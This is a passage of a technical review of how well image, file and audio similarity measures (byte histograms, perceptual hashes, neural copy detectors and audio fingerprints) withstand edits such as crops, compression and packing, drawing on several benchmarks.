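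Part of this improvement came from training on more aggressive edits. When Lu and colleagues retrained with the milder edits of a rival method, the results fell to 25.4 and 28.1%. Most of the advantage remained, so it must come from the rest of the method, probably the pixel tracking. Their claim of superior generalisation to unseen edits is accurate relative to rivals, but the same two types of network score much higher on DISC21, at 70.5 and 72.3%. Their results on unseen edits are also well below the 42.8% that Wang and colleagues got from a plainer method with 90 training edits, although the two training sets differ in other ways too.

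AnyPattern is limited as evidence about everyday copies because the withheld edits are rare and severe, and the queries combine several of them. It also has only one division into 90 and ten, so withholding a different ten might give a smaller or larger gap. Nobody has used it to withhold a whole type of edit, such as all crops or all colour changes, which would come closest to the question Azarafrooz and Brock left open.

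### Audio models and their own training edits

Such an experiment could use existing models for audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from a short and often distorted excerpt, because these models were trained on different edits. NAFP, a widely used neural fingerprint, is trained on background noise and short reverberation, and GraFPrint on noise and longer reverberation. *PeakNetFP* (2025) uses the same recordings as an earlier fingerprint but replaces the training edits with time stretching. It tests tempos from half to double the original speed, so the test edit is again of a type used in training.

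*Scalable Evaluation for Audio Identification via Synthetic Latent Fingerprint Generation* (2025) tests several of these models, each on separate queries made with the edits that model was trained on. This is reasonable for measuring how each model's performance changes as the registry grows, but it doesn't show how well a fingerprint trained on one kind of edit, such as added noise, works on another, such as a faster tempo.

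*Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Effective Audio Fingerprinting through a Real-World* (2025) compares two versions of the same network, NAFP, on a registry of 26,016 songs. One was trained with NAFP's original edits and the other with a new selection. The new selection gave substantially better results at every excerpt length and every level of distortion. A likely reason is that the new edits matched the test more closely, since the same researchers designed both. On 15-second excerpts, the longest tested, a hand-designed fingerprint called Dejavu still did slightly better than both versions.

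Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, start from networks already trained on large amounts of music and train them on a wider range of edits, including time stretching, pitch changes, compression and filtering. Their fingerprints outperform NAFP and GraFPrint, but because both the network and the edits changed, the comparison doesn't isolate how much the wider range contributed. To find out, someone would have to train the same network several times, leaving out one family of edits each time, and test every version on all the families.

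## What the choice of features decides before any training

Some successes and failures of a similarity measure follow from its features alone, so they can be found without training a model. Let φ(f) be the features extracted from a file f. The model scores files a and b using only φ(a) and φ(b). If two different files have identical features, they get the same score against any third file, however long the model is trained. If an edit leaves the features unchanged, every model that uses them tolerates the edit, even an untrained one. Most edits change the features to some degree, and simple arithmetic often shows how much change the model has to tolerate.

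### Byte counts under small edits

akash's features are two histograms of byte values, one of the file as it stands and one after a rotation by four bits. Azarafrooz and Brock do not calculate how far an edit can move these counts, but the limits follow from their definition. Changing one byte lowers one plain count by one and raises another by one, so k changed bytes move the plain histogram by at most 2k in total. In the rotated file, each byte combines halves of two neighbours. One changed byte can therefore alter two rotated bytes, and the limit rises to 4k.

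The table lists the limits for several edits, with examples for a one-million-byte program. The counts in each of the program's histograms add up to one million.

| Edit | Plain histogram moves by | Rotated histogram moves by | Example | Largest change, plain / rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k bits flipped | at most 2k | at most 2k | 500 bits | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| k bytes changed | at most 2k | at most 4k | 500 bytes | 0.1% / 0.2% |
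| n bytes inserted in one place | n | at most n + 2 | 4,000 bytes | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| File cut into n blocks and reordered | 0 | at most 2n | 250 blocks | 0% / 0.05% |

sahash, the hand-designed hash that supplied akash's features, relies on the same arithmetic in reverse. For two files of equal length, Breitinger, Ziroff and colleagues (2014), in *Similarity Hashing Based on Levenshtein Distances*, add up the differences between the counts and divide by two for the plain histogram or four for the rotated one. The larger result is a lower bound on the number of edits between the files. When they made up to 700 random edits to files of 250 KB, the bound stayed below 282, presumably because some edits remove byte values that others add.

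The threshold of 282 came from comparing 12,935 documents and pictures with one another, about 84 million pairs. In a manual check of the pairs from the smallest distance upwards, the first false match appeared at 283. The counts and the file lengths, which both enter the distance, therefore separated unrelated files from lightly edited copies in that collection without any training.

This makes sahash's 31% detection rate in the akash experiment hard to explain. A copy with 282 flipped bits or fewer cannot exceed the distance threshold. If the number of flips in the test files ranged evenly from 1 to 500, at least 56% of the files should have met that threshold. The extra misses may come from the uneva condition, which was stricter for sahash than for akash, or from abrupt jumps in the remainders that sahash stores. In either case, the 31% rate is not evidence that untrained counts perform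 badly under bit substitutions.

An even cruder rule, matching any two files of equal length, would have detected every copy, because bit substitution never changes a file's length. The rule would also match unrelated files of the same length, but its success on the copies shows that a high detection rate on this edit is weak evidence of learning.

Stable features do not guarantee a stable digest, because a network can magnify small differences. If akash's first layer uses Fourier features with the random weights given in the paper, one flipped bit changes four counts by one each, which shifts the input of a typical cosine by about two radians, almost a third of a cycle. A few hundred flips would then scramble the layer's output. Since akash did tolerate hundreds of flips, Azarafrooz and Brock probably scaled the counts down first, although they do not mention it. Guaranteeing tolerance also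 requires a limit on how strongly the network magnifies changes, which formal certificates provide.

### Byte counts after packing

Compression has a much larger effect, because it makes all byte values about equally frequent. The usual measure of this evenness is the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of bytes with value i. H reaches its maximum of 8 when all 256 values are equally frequent. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2020), in *EnCoD*, computed it for fragments of common file types. For fragments of 2,048 bytes, the values for zip, rar, JPEG and MP3 overlapped with those for encrypted data.

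An idealised example shows how packing affects a comparison of histograms. Suppose a quarter of a program's bytes are zeros, and packing makes all byte values equally likely. The share of zeros falls from 25% to 0.4%, and the other shares rise by the same amount in total, so the absolute differences between the original and packed histograms add up to at least 49%. For two unrelated packed programs of a million bytes each, every count is about 3,906, give or take 62, and the absolute differences add up to only about 1.8%. The packed program is therefore much closer to an unrelated packed program than to its own original. A threshold loose enough to match it with the original would match nearly all packed files with one another.

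Real packed programs are less uniform than this example because they contain headers and unpacking code, but the example is consistent with akash's failure to detect any of the files packed with UPX. A strict threshold can still match two versions of a packed file that differ only by 500 flipped bits, because the flips change the histogram by at most 0.1%, well below the 1.8% difference between unrelated packed files.

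Byte counts still contain some traces of structure after compression. De Gaspari and colleagues trained a neural network only on byte histograms, and it correctly identified the type of a 2,048-byte fragment about 90% of the time. The types included encrypted data and several compressed formats. These traces mostly reflect the compression or encryption method, which is of little use for finding the original. A similarity model trained on packed programs might even learn to recognise the packer and wrongly match unrelated programs that share it.

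### Different files with the same counts

A histogram also discards the order of the bytes, which makes some false matches unavoidable. Breitinger and colleagues point out that anyone can defeat a comparison of length and byte frequency by reordering the bytes, which is why they added the rotated histogram.

The protection is weak against the movement of large blocks. Cutting a million-byte program into 250 blocks and shuffling them leaves the plain histogram unchanged and alters the rotated one only where blocks meet, by at most 500 counts. Flipping 500 bits can change the two histograms by up to 2,000 counts in total. The shuffled file would almost certainly not run, yet its features may be closer to the original's than those of a working copy with a few hundred harmless flips. A measure trained on these counts therefore cannot reliably reject the shuffled file and accept the working copy.

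Breitinger and colleagues added uneva, the measure of irregular spread, as a further safeguard. akash reuses this hand-written rule, which gives it most of its sensitivity to order. Unrelated programs rarely have matching histograms by chance, but an attacker can produce them deliberately.

### One picture as pixels and as a JPEG

Rotating an uncompressed bitmap of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels by 90 degrees moves every pixel but leaves its three bytes unchanged. The histogram of the 36 million pixel bytes is therefore identical. A similarity measure that uses only this histogram is perfectly robust to the rotation, but it also gives a perfect score to a version with all the pixels in random order, which looks like noise.

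Brightening the bitmap by one level changes nearly every byte, so the limit of 2k allows a very large change in the counts. The actual change can be small, because the whole histogram shifts by one place. If the histogram has a single smooth peak and the most common value accounts for 1% of the bytes, the differences add up to 2% of the bytes. The bounds in the table are maximums, so an edit that makes more changes than they cover may still be easy to tolerate.

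A JPEG of the brightened picture bears little resemblance at byte level to a JPEG of the original. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, applies the DCT to each block, rounds the coefficients and writes them in a Huffman code, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) note in *Bytes Are All You Need* that these codes do not begin and end at byte boundaries. Brightening changes some rounded coefficients, and some of the new values have codes of a different length, which shifts all the bits that follow. For example, one extra 0 bit in front of the bytes B2 71 turns them into 59 38. The bytes after that point therefore differ, even where the picture is the same, until another change happens to restore the alignment.

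Sound files behave the same way. *Transformers from Compressed Representations* (Leon Alcazar, Soldan and colleagues, 2025) reports that MP3s of one recording at 20 and 32 kilobits per second differ in about 90% of their byte values. Two random byte streams would differ in 99.6%, so almost all the agreement between the files is gone, although listeners are supposed to notice hardly any difference.

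### Information that survives but is hard to use

A JPEG or MP3 still contains its picture or sound, so the histogram argument does not apply to models that take the bytes in order. It is still unclear whether those models can learn to use information that the compressor has rearranged.

Horton and colleagues developed ByteFormer, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories directly from file bytes. They trained and tested a separate version for each file format. Accuracy was 77.3% for uncompressed TIFF files and 65.9% for JPEGs at the highest quality setting. For JPEGs at quality 60, a network with the settings chosen for TIFF reached 31.8%, and processing the bytes in smaller groups raised this to 62.5%. The files contained the information in both cases, but the network's design determined how much of it the network could use. These figures don't measure how well a network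 can match a TIFF with its JPEG copy, because no version had to handle both formats.

Leon Alcazar and colleagues split MP3 files into their frames, each about 144 bytes long and holding roughly 35 milliseconds of sound. Their network turns each frame into one vector and then combines the vectors. It recognised 91.2% of spoken words in a standard collection, compared with 92.6% for a similar network that used a spectrogram of the decoded sound. They also report that training on several bit rates helped. A learned hash for MP3s could use the same design, although identifying a particular recording of a word is harder than recognising the word.

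Stronger compression can prevent a model from learning from a file's contents even when no information is lost. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) describes language models trained on text after arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one very precise fraction. The models predicted the compressed text no better than chance, even when the coder used only fixed character frequencies, so the difficulty lay in the coding procedure. Restarting the coder every 16 bits made the text learnable again. Text compressed with gzip, a weaker method, was learnable without restarts, but the results were not competitive.

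Packers compress programs to varying degrees, and some also encrypt them. The experiments with text suggest that a byte-level model might learn something from lightly compressed programs and nothing from others. They show that a model can fail to learn from a file's bytes even when the original file can be recovered from them, but they are not evidence about malware.

### Coarse patterns under recompression, cropping and mirroring

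pHash is very stable under JPEG compression because it takes its DCT patterns from a shrunken grey copy of the image, usually 32 by 32 cells. At quality 30, the standard JPEG tables round the average brightness of each eight-by-eight block by at most about 1.7 levels out of 255. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, each cell covers roughly 180 such blocks, so most of these errors cancel. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, recompressed 250,000 smaller photographs at this quality, and 84% kept exactly the same pHash.

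Cropping changes the patterns themselves. Let x run from 0 to 1 across the original picture and x′ across a crop that keeps the middle half, so that x = 1/4 + x′/2. A pattern with four half-cycles across the original then becomes

cos(4πx) = cos(π + 2πx′) = −cos(2πx′)

If a crop keeps the central half of an image's width and height, a pattern with four half-cycles across the original has two in the crop and the opposite sign, so it contributes to a different coefficient. pHash keeps only patterns with up to seven half-cycles in each direction. The crop's patterns with five to seven half-cycles come largely from patterns with nine to fifteen in the original. The original's digest does not contain those, so no method of comparing the two digests can restore them. Milder crops shift the patterns less, but McKeown and Buchanan found that removing 5% from each side still changed about 11 of the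 64 bits on average.

Aubin and colleagues blame pHash's failures with both crops and flips on the fact that it keeps only the coarsest patterns. This explains the crops but not the flips. A mirror flip replaces x with 1 − x, and

cos(πu(1 − x)) = (−1)ᵘ cos(πux)

where u is the number of half-cycles. Patterns with an even u stay the same and those with an odd u change sign, so about half of the bits flip and the rest do not. The measurements fit this. In McKeown and Buchanan's test, mirrored copies differed from their originals in 49% of bits on average, about the same as unrelated pictures, but the distances varied only half as much. The digest still contains what is needed for a match, and an operator can recover it by also hashing the mirror image of each query.

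No equally efficient remedy exists for crops. The operator can register several crops of every picture, but this multiplies the number of registered digests and with it the expected number of false matches. A crop of unforeseen size or position may still fail to match.

A learned descriptor that takes pixels as input can use everything in the remaining half of the photograph, so it does not have pHash's problem. Its features still allow a match if the crop contains a recognisable face or building, but if only blue sky is left, any measure must either miss the crop or match it to many other pictures. Between these extremes, the detection rate depends on how well the network uses what is left, which only tests can show.

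### Decoding before comparison

One way to handle the problems with compressed files is to decode them first. Horton and colleagues note that the file format makes no difference to an ordinary image classifier, because software turns every file into pixels before classification. The same is true of similarity measures that work on pixels. A PNG and a TIFF made from one bitmap decode to the same pixels, so any such measure gives them identical digests. A decoded JPEG has small errors in its pixel values but no displaced bytes. Unpacking a program restores much of its original code, so akash would probably have matched many of the UPX files if Azarafrooz and Brock had unpacked them first.

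Decoding undoes only the file encoding. A cropped picture is still cropped, and a program that its author rewrote before packing still differs from the original after unpacking.

Decoding files before comparing them also makes the system more complicated, because it requires a working decoder for every format in the collection and adds to the processing time. Breitinger and colleagues accept that converting a JPEG to a PNG hides the similarity from byte-level tools, but value these tools because they are fast and work on any file type. On an old laptop, the byte-level tool sahash processed 100 megabytes in 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the cryptographic hash SHA-1.

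Investigators who recover data from a damaged disk or inspect network traffic often have only fragments, without the headers that a decoder needs. De Gaspari and colleagues expect that parsing such fragments would take too much computing time, and doubt that very short ones contain any recognisable structure. A packed program may be complete, but the analyst may have to run it to unpack its code.

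An operator could limit this computation by using a fast classifier to decide which files to send to a decoder or unpacker. It could be similar to the networks that De Gaspari and colleagues built to tell compressed from encrypted fragments, which take less than half a millisecond per fragment. De Gaspari and colleagues advise against basing automatic security decisions on any such classifier alone. If the classifier missed a packed file, that file would stay in the byte-level comparison, which is likely to fail on it.

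The alternative is to train a byte-level model on many encodings of the same content, as Leon Alcazar and colleagues did by varying the bit rate. Most of the work then happens during training rather than at every comparison, but decoders are still needed. ByteFormer, for example, needs no decoding when in use, but its training pictures were decoded, edited and saved again in the chosen format. The designer also has to anticipate which encoders and settings will occur, whereas a decoder handles any valid file in its format.

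Decoding a file into pixels also discards information. A JPEG can carry extra data after the end of the picture, which most viewers ignore. Two files that differ only in this data have the same pixels, so a measure based on pixels gives them a perfect score. That suits someone removing duplicate photographs, but an examiner looking for hidden messages also needs to compare the bytes.

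## Tests on edited images

Coarse hashes should survive recompression but fail on crops, given how they are calculated. Learned descriptors are much harder to predict from their calculations, so they have to be tested by editing pictures, searching for the originals and counting the matches. Two benchmarks, from 2022 and 2026, tested hashes and neural networks side by side in this way.

### An early comparison with a small database

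Vallez, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2022), in *Needle In A Haystack, Fast*, compared 16 methods for researchers who trace pictures through social media. They put half of a public image collection into a database, drew 100 pictures from the database and 100 from outside it, and made 58 edited versions of each. The edits included noise, blur, JPEG compression, crops, rotations, added text and changes to colour and contrast.

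Hashes handled noise, blur and compression well. Only neural networks handled strong geometric edits, and they still had difficulty with the strongest crops and rotations. Keypoint methods, which match small distinctive patches such as corners, failed on pictures with captions. Vallez and colleagues attribute this to keypoints tending to fall on the lettering. Their matching rule probably made the problem worse, because it declared two pictures the same if a single patch matched, and the same letter looks similar in different captions.

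They recommended SimCLR v2, a network trained contrastively, and dHash, a 64-bit hash that records whether each cell of a shrunken picture is brighter than its neighbour. dHash ran about ten times faster than SimCLR v2.

The recommendation is based mainly on a score that averages over all thresholds, including very lenient ones. Even at the stricter thresholds that Vallez and colleagues list, about 0.5% of pictures from outside the 250-picture database matched something in it. That is roughly one false match in 50,000 comparisons. At the same rate, a registry of a million pictures would produce about 20 false matches per query.

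These thresholds also gave different false-positive rates on other pictures. On 43,660 memes from Reddit, the rate for an older SimCLR network rose from 0.55% to 13%, while the rate for dHash fell from 0.65% to 0.05%. The meme database held only 128 pictures, so its size cannot explain the rise.

### Twenty-one descriptors and 35 edits

Kazempourradi and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark for much larger registries. They work for a company that develops content provenance software, although it makes none of the methods they tested. A provenance service keeps a signed record of where a picture came from. Platforms often strip this record when someone uploads the picture, and the service can then restore it only by recognising the picture itself. A false match attaches someone else's record, so the service needs a strict threshold.

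The registry held 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. Kazempourradi and colleagues picked 2,000 of them, made 35 edited copies of each, and used the copies and the unedited originals as 72,000 search queries. They made the same edits to photographs of unregistered products, and used half of these photographs to set each descriptor's threshold and the other half to check it.

The crops kept between 30% and 90% of each side, and the rotations were 5, 15 or 90 degrees. Other edits changed the compression, size, colour, brightness or sharpness. The overlays ranged from adding a line of text to pasting the whole picture at half size onto another photograph. Two edits applied several changes in sequence, and one of these shrank, recompressed and cropped a picture as a social media platform might.

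Thirteen of the 21 descriptors are hashes computed by fixed rules. They include PDQ and the ISCC Image-Code, an international standard that trims plain borders from an image and then applies a DCT to a 32-by-32 greyscale version. Four descriptors come from general-purpose networks. Three of these are versions of DINOv2, which was trained on images alone: a small one (S), a larger one (B) and one condensed to 256 bits. The fourth is OpenCLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The remaining four descriptors are copy detectors, including SSCD and the winner of the descriptor track of the Image Similarity Challenge 2021 (ISC21), both trained on the challenge's dataset, DISC21.

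The table gives results for ten of the descriptors at a pair-level false-match rate of one in ten million. In this registry, that is about one expected false match per hundred queries. The last column is the detection rate divided by Recall@1.

| Descriptor | Recall@1 (%) | Detection rate (%) | Share of correct first places that pass the threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 91.9 | 75.5 | 82 |
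| SSCD | 92.9 | 71.2 | 77 |
| DINOv2-B | 87.2 | 65.0 | 75 |
| DINOv2-S | 87.7 | 61.2 | 70 |
| PDQ, with flips and quarter turns | 62.3 | 54.6 | 88 |
| PDQ | 57.9 | 49.5 | 85 |
| ISCC Image-Code, 64 bits | 55.8 | 42.7 | 77 |
| pHash, 64 bits | 56.3 | 37.3 | 66 |
| OpenCLIP | 86.4 | 35.6 | 41 |
| dHash | 56.0 | 0 | 0 |

The copy detectors score highest, followed by DINOv2 and then the hashes. SSCD scores 10 points higher than DINOv2-S (95% interval 8.4 to 11.5), so the choice of test photographs does not explain the difference. DISC21 is licensed only for non-commercial research, which makes it unclear whether SSCD and the ISC21 winner can be used commercially, so a company may have to settle for DINOv2-B.

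Smaller differences between methods depend on the threshold. A larger version of SSCD detected 76.3% at a query-level false-match rate of 1%, level with the ISC21 winner. At the pair-level rate used in the table, it detected 70.3%, slightly below the smaller SSCD. The two thresholds allow almost the same number of errors in the calibration data, 277 queries and 274 pairs. However, an unregistered photograph that matches five registered ones counts once under the first rule and five times under the second. The 95% interval for the larger SSCD at the pair-level rate runs from 69% to 77%, which is too wide to rank it against the other methods.

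Each percentage in the table is also an equally weighted average over the 35 edits and the unedited original. PDQ's Recall@1 of 57.9% is about what it would score if it found every copy under 21 of these 36 conditions and none under the other 15. A platform whose users mostly recompress and resize pictures would see much better results than the table suggests, and a platform full of screenshots would see much worse ones.

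### Results by type of edit

The results for individual edits use Recall@1. Compression, rescaling and changes to colour or brightness barely lowered it for either hashes or networks. The colour edits applied the same change to the whole picture, such as turning it grey.

Hashes did worse than neural embeddings on geometric edits. After a centred crop that kept 70% of each side, about half the area, PDQ ranked the original first for 0% of images, the ISCC code for 12%, DINOv2-S for 91% and SSCD for 98%. PDQ also fell to 0% when images were rotated by 15 degrees, and the other hashes did little better.

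Flips and quarter turns are easier to correct for than a rotation of, say, 15 degrees, because they combine in only eight ways. One version of PDQ compares all eight variants of the query with the registry, and its detection rate is 5.1 points higher than that of plain PDQ. The benchmark includes one flip and one quarter turn, which together account for 5.6 points, so the extra comparisons recovered nearly all of the flipped and turned copies.

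A single step in a hash's design can determine how well it handles a type of edit. The ISCC code trims plain borders, so it was the only hash to withstand 25% padding, with a Recall@1 of 100%. But added noise reduced its Recall@1 to 52%, while PDQ's stayed at 100%.

The ISCC code tolerates crops well but is vulnerable to invisible watermarks, a much weaker edit. When Kazempourradi and colleagues embedded one in the registered photographs, 62% of the ISCC codes no longer matched those of the unmarked originals. They suspect that a faint residue in the white background changes what the software trims. At the same strict threshold, SSCD lost 17.7% of its matches, DINOv2-S 5.7% and PDQ only 0.3%. A service that watermarks its pictures can avoid the problem by registering the marked version. Doing so raised the ISCC code's detection rate on edited, watermarked copies from 19% to 47%.

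Nearly every method did poorly on overlays and screenshots. When the registered picture appeared at half size on top of another photograph, the ISC21 winner ranked the original first in 58% of cases, and the best general-purpose network did so in 21%. For screenshots, the best copy detector reached 18% and the best general-purpose network 4%. No hash found any of these copies.

A crop fills the frame with part of the original, while a half-size overlay shrinks the whole original into part of the frame and surrounds it with other content. With an overlay, the query contains the registered picture but does not resemble it as a whole. If a descriptor summarises the entire frame in one vector, the surroundings shift that vector towards whatever they show.

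### Why Recall@1 flatters a model

OpenCLIP ranked the original first for 86.4% of the queries (Recall@1), almost as often as DINOv2, while PDQ did so for just 57.9%. But at the strict threshold, PDQ detected 49.5% and OpenCLIP only 35.6%, so an operator who needs a strict threshold would do better with PDQ despite its lower Recall@1.

To rank first, the original only has to score higher than the other registered pictures, but the threshold also has to exclude almost all false matches from unregistered pictures. OpenCLIP learned from captions, and one caption can fit hundreds of photographs of white mugs, so the vectors of those photographs probably lie close together. A cropped photograph of a mug may still be slightly closer to its own original than to any other. But an unregistered mug photograph will score nearly as high against one of the registered ones, and a threshold that excludes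 it also rejects many of the cropped copies.

DINOv2 has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In its S version, 30% of correct top-ranked matches fall below the threshold. For the ISC21 winner the figure is 18%, perhaps partly because its developers added negative-embedding subtraction, a step meant to move each picture's vector away from those of similar but different pictures.

Distances between short hashes are whole numbers, so a threshold can only move in steps, and even the strictest threshold, zero, may allow too many false matches. dHash, one of the two methods that Vallez and colleagues recommended, detected 31.3% of the copies at a query-level false-match rate of 1%, but none at a pair-level rate of one in ten million. pHash detected 37.3% at the same pair-level rate, but its 95% interval extends to zero because no threshold was strict enough in some resamples of the calibration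 data. At a pair-level rate of one in a hundred million, pHash and the 64-bit ISCC code also detected none, while SSCD lost only 1.5 percentage points and DINOv2-S lost 4.1.

Another hash, wHash, detected nothing even at the less strict query-level rate, and older data can explain this. In a collection of about a million photographs, McKeown and Buchanan found 5,527 with the same wHash code. These photographs alone form about 15 million matching pairs out of the collection's 500 billion pairs, a rate of three in 100,000. That is 300 times the benchmark's pair-level target, and no threshold can lower it because the codes are identical.

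Given the gap between Recall@1 and detection, the operator could accept weaker scores and then check each candidate against the stored original. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this with software that finds matching patches in the two pictures and counts how many fit one geometric transformation. With a looser threshold for DINOv2-S and a requirement of 12 such patches, detection rose from 61.2% to 79.3%, but the share of unregistered queries with a false match also rose, from 0.7% to 16.4%. To bring the false matches back down, they had to require 266 patches, and detection fell to 26.8%.

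The check helped so little largely because many of the false matches were near-copies of registered designs, which also match geometrically. It also examined only the top-ranked candidate, so it could not find the original of an overlay or screenshot if that original ranked lower.

### Edits to part of a picture

Someone who alters a picture to deceive usually leaves most of it unchanged. To imitate this, Kazempourradi and colleagues altered a patch covering 1, 3, 10 or 25% of each of 500 registered photographs. They pasted in material from another photograph or another part of the same one, painted over the patch to match its surroundings, changed its colours, or replaced it with a label bearing new text. They then recompressed some of the results, shrank them, or cropped them to 90% of each side. This produced 6,000 edited pictures.

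SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of the edited pictures, DINOv2-S for 93.4%, PDQ for 74.6% and the ISCC code for 50.2%. Three quarters of the pictures were not cropped, which is close to PDQ's result, so cropping may account for most of PDQ's misses and the altered patches for few.

With the threshold set for a query-level false-match rate of 1%, SSCD's score stayed above it for 99% of pictures with 1% of their area replaced, but for only 33% of those with 25% replaced. Its Recall@1 of 97.9% does not reflect this drop. Replacing a quarter of a picture removes less of it than a 70% crop does, but the new material, like the surroundings of an overlay, is also encoded in the vector.

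Small edits cause a different problem, because a price, a date or a face in a crowd can fit in one per cent of a photograph. A provenance service that matches the edited picture to its original has found the right record, but the match doesn't show that the picture is unaltered. A score below the threshold doesn't show tampering either, since a harmless screenshot also produces one.

Once the service has found the original, however, it can compare the query with it. Kazempourradi and colleagues aligned the two pictures, blurred them slightly and marked the pixels that differed. They scored the result by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the marked pixels belong to the edit and most of the edit is marked. The average was 0.75 when the software received the correct original. Added text was the easiest edit to locate, at 0.93. Patches painted over by a neural network were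 the hardest, at 0.56, partly because filling in a plain background changes few pixels.

When a descriptor had to find the original first, the average fell to 0.73 with SSCD, 0.69 with DINOv2-S, 0.53 with PDQ and 0.35 with the ISCC code. These figures come from accepting the top-ranked picture whatever its score. They would be lower with a calibrated threshold, especially for large edits.

### Familiar edits and the DISC21 test

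Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested the descriptors on part of DISC21, using 25,000 registered pictures, 3,000 edited copies and 3,000 queries that had no original in the registry. They report that the DISC21 queries use the same library of edits that was used to train SSCD and the ISC21 winner. The table compares μAP on the two collections.

| Descriptor | Training on DISC21 | Product photographs (μAP in %) | DISC21 (μAP in %) | Change (points) |
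|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | Yes | 81.5 | 91.7 | +10.2 |
| SSCD | Yes | 76.3 | 79.5 | +3.2 |
| DINOv2-S | No | 70.3 | 44.4 | −25.9 |
| OpenCLIP | No | 65.7 | 23.4 | −42.3 |
| PDQ | No | 52.0 | 29.5 | −22.5 |
| ISCC Image-Code, 64 bits | No | 49.1 | 26.9 | −22.2 |

SSCD leads DINOv2-S by 6 points on product photographs and by 35 on DISC21. The ISC21 winner's lead over DINOv2-S grows from 11 points to 47. These differences between the two datasets are the strongest sign in the benchmark that the edits used in training affect the ranking. An operator who chose between SSCD and DINOv2 using published DISC21 scores would expect a far larger difference than the one measured on product photographs.

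Besides the familiarity of the edits, the kind of picture may help explain why SSCD's lead is smaller on the product photographs. DISC21 consists of ordinary photographs, and the two copy detectors were trained on similar pictures. Product photographs usually show one object on a white background. This may suit DINOv2, because a crop often removes little but background and leaves an object that a general-purpose network can recognise.

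DISC21 is also a harder test, despite its smaller registry. PDQ and the ISCC code have no training, so unfamiliar edits cannot explain why each lost about 22 points. DINOv2-S lost only slightly more. SSCD and the ISC21 winner, however, improved, perhaps simply because they are better at difficult edits in general. Even on product photographs, the ISC21 winner scored 58% on half-size overlays, against at most 21% for the general-purpose networks, and a test with more edits of this sort would widen the overall gap.

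But the copy detectors may have been trained on similar overlays. Kazempourradi and colleagues modelled their captions, emoji, overlays and screenshots on AugLy, an open-source library of edits, and the detectors' developers probably trained with the same library. If so, the product photographs also included some familiar edits, and comparing them with a test that included more could understate how much familiarity helps.

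To separate these causes, a tester could apply the DISC21 edits to product photographs and the benchmark's own edits to DISC21 photographs. If SSCD's lead depended on the edits, their familiarity or difficulty would be responsible, and if it depended on the pictures, their content would be. Until then, the experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence, because it changed the μAP by about 26 points just by widening the range of training edits. Training edits can therefore produce differences nearly as large as the 29-point growth in SSCD's lead, but how much of that growth they caused is unknown.

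Adding more models or pictures to a benchmark of finished models cannot isolate the effect of training edits. SSCD and DINOv2 differ in their networks, training pictures and training objectives as well as their training edits, so comparing them does not show what the edits contributed. Kazempourradi and colleagues also do not list the edits used to train each model. When a descriptor fails on screenshots, the cause may be a gap in its training or the difficulty of the edit.

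Successes are equally hard to interpret. DINOv2-S ranked the original first for 91% of the 70% crops, although it was not built to detect copies. This may reflect training on crops rather than generalisation, because self-supervised image models commonly learn by comparing crops of the same picture. SSCD's 98% may also be due largely to training on crops, but only retraining without them could show this.

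## Tests on edited audio and video

People can change a recording's timing as well as its content, for example by cutting out a few seconds, speeding it up or playing it in a noisy room. The 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues also measures how such changes affect audio and video digests, which the field calls fingerprints.

### How audio fingerprints work

The main designs start from a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The open-source tool audfprint, which is similar to the Shazam app, finds peaks in the spectrogram, or points that are louder than their surroundings. It pairs each peak with a few later ones and hashes each pair's two frequencies and the time between them into 20 bits. The registry stores each hash with its position in the track.

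To search, audfprint looks up the query's hashes and subtracts their positions in the query from the stored positions. If the query starts 12 seconds into a song, a pair of peaks at 3 seconds in the query is at 15 seconds in the song. Correct matches therefore all give a difference of 12 seconds, while the differences for accidental matches vary. The score is the number of matching hashes that have the same difference.

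Chromaprint belongs to the sub-band designs, which compare the energy in neighbouring frequency bands. In the original version, from Philips, a bit is 1 if

[E(t, b) − E(t, b+1)] − [E(t−1, b) − E(t−1, b+1)] > 0

where E(t, b) is the energy in band b at moment t. The bit records whether the difference between two neighbouring bands has grown since the previous moment. Chromaprint uses a variant with twelve bands, one for each note of the scale in all octaves. It produces a sequence of short codes, several per second. The benchmark's search finds the offset at which most codes agree, then counts the bits that differ there.

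Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, replaced such rules with a network called NMFP. It turns one second of sound into a vector and starts a new segment every half second. Its training uses a triplet loss:

L = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + 0.5)

Here a is the vector of a clean segment, p is the vector of an edited copy, and n is the vector of a segment from another track. The loss is zero when p is closer to a than n is, by a margin of at least 0.5.

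CLAP, a general-purpose network, learned to match sounds with written descriptions. The benchmark averages CLAP's vectors over a whole file, so the digest describes what the recording sounds like but contains no timing information.

### Results for 20 audio edits

The registry held 1,000 registered recordings and 5,350 others. Most were 30-second music tracks from the Free Music Archive (FMA), and the rest were recordings of people reading aloud. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 20 edited copies of each registered recording and searched for these copies and the unedited originals. The threshold was meant to give a query-level false-match rate of 1%, and the actual rate on new queries was between 0.8% and 1.9%.

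The last three columns of the table give Recall@1 for individual edits. The ISCC Audio-Code condenses Chromaprint's whole sequence into a single code.

| Method | Recall@1, all queries (%) | Detection rate (%) | 10-second music excerpt (%) | Two semitones higher (%) | Simulated re-recording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | 90.5 | 86.2 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Chromaprint | 80.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 1 | 45 |
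| audfprint | 85.1 | 66.0 | 98 | 7 | 85 |
| ISCC Audio-Code, 256 bits | 74.9 | 45.4 | 56 | 1 | 34 |
| CLAP | 70.7 | 38.6 | 96 | 91 | 23 |

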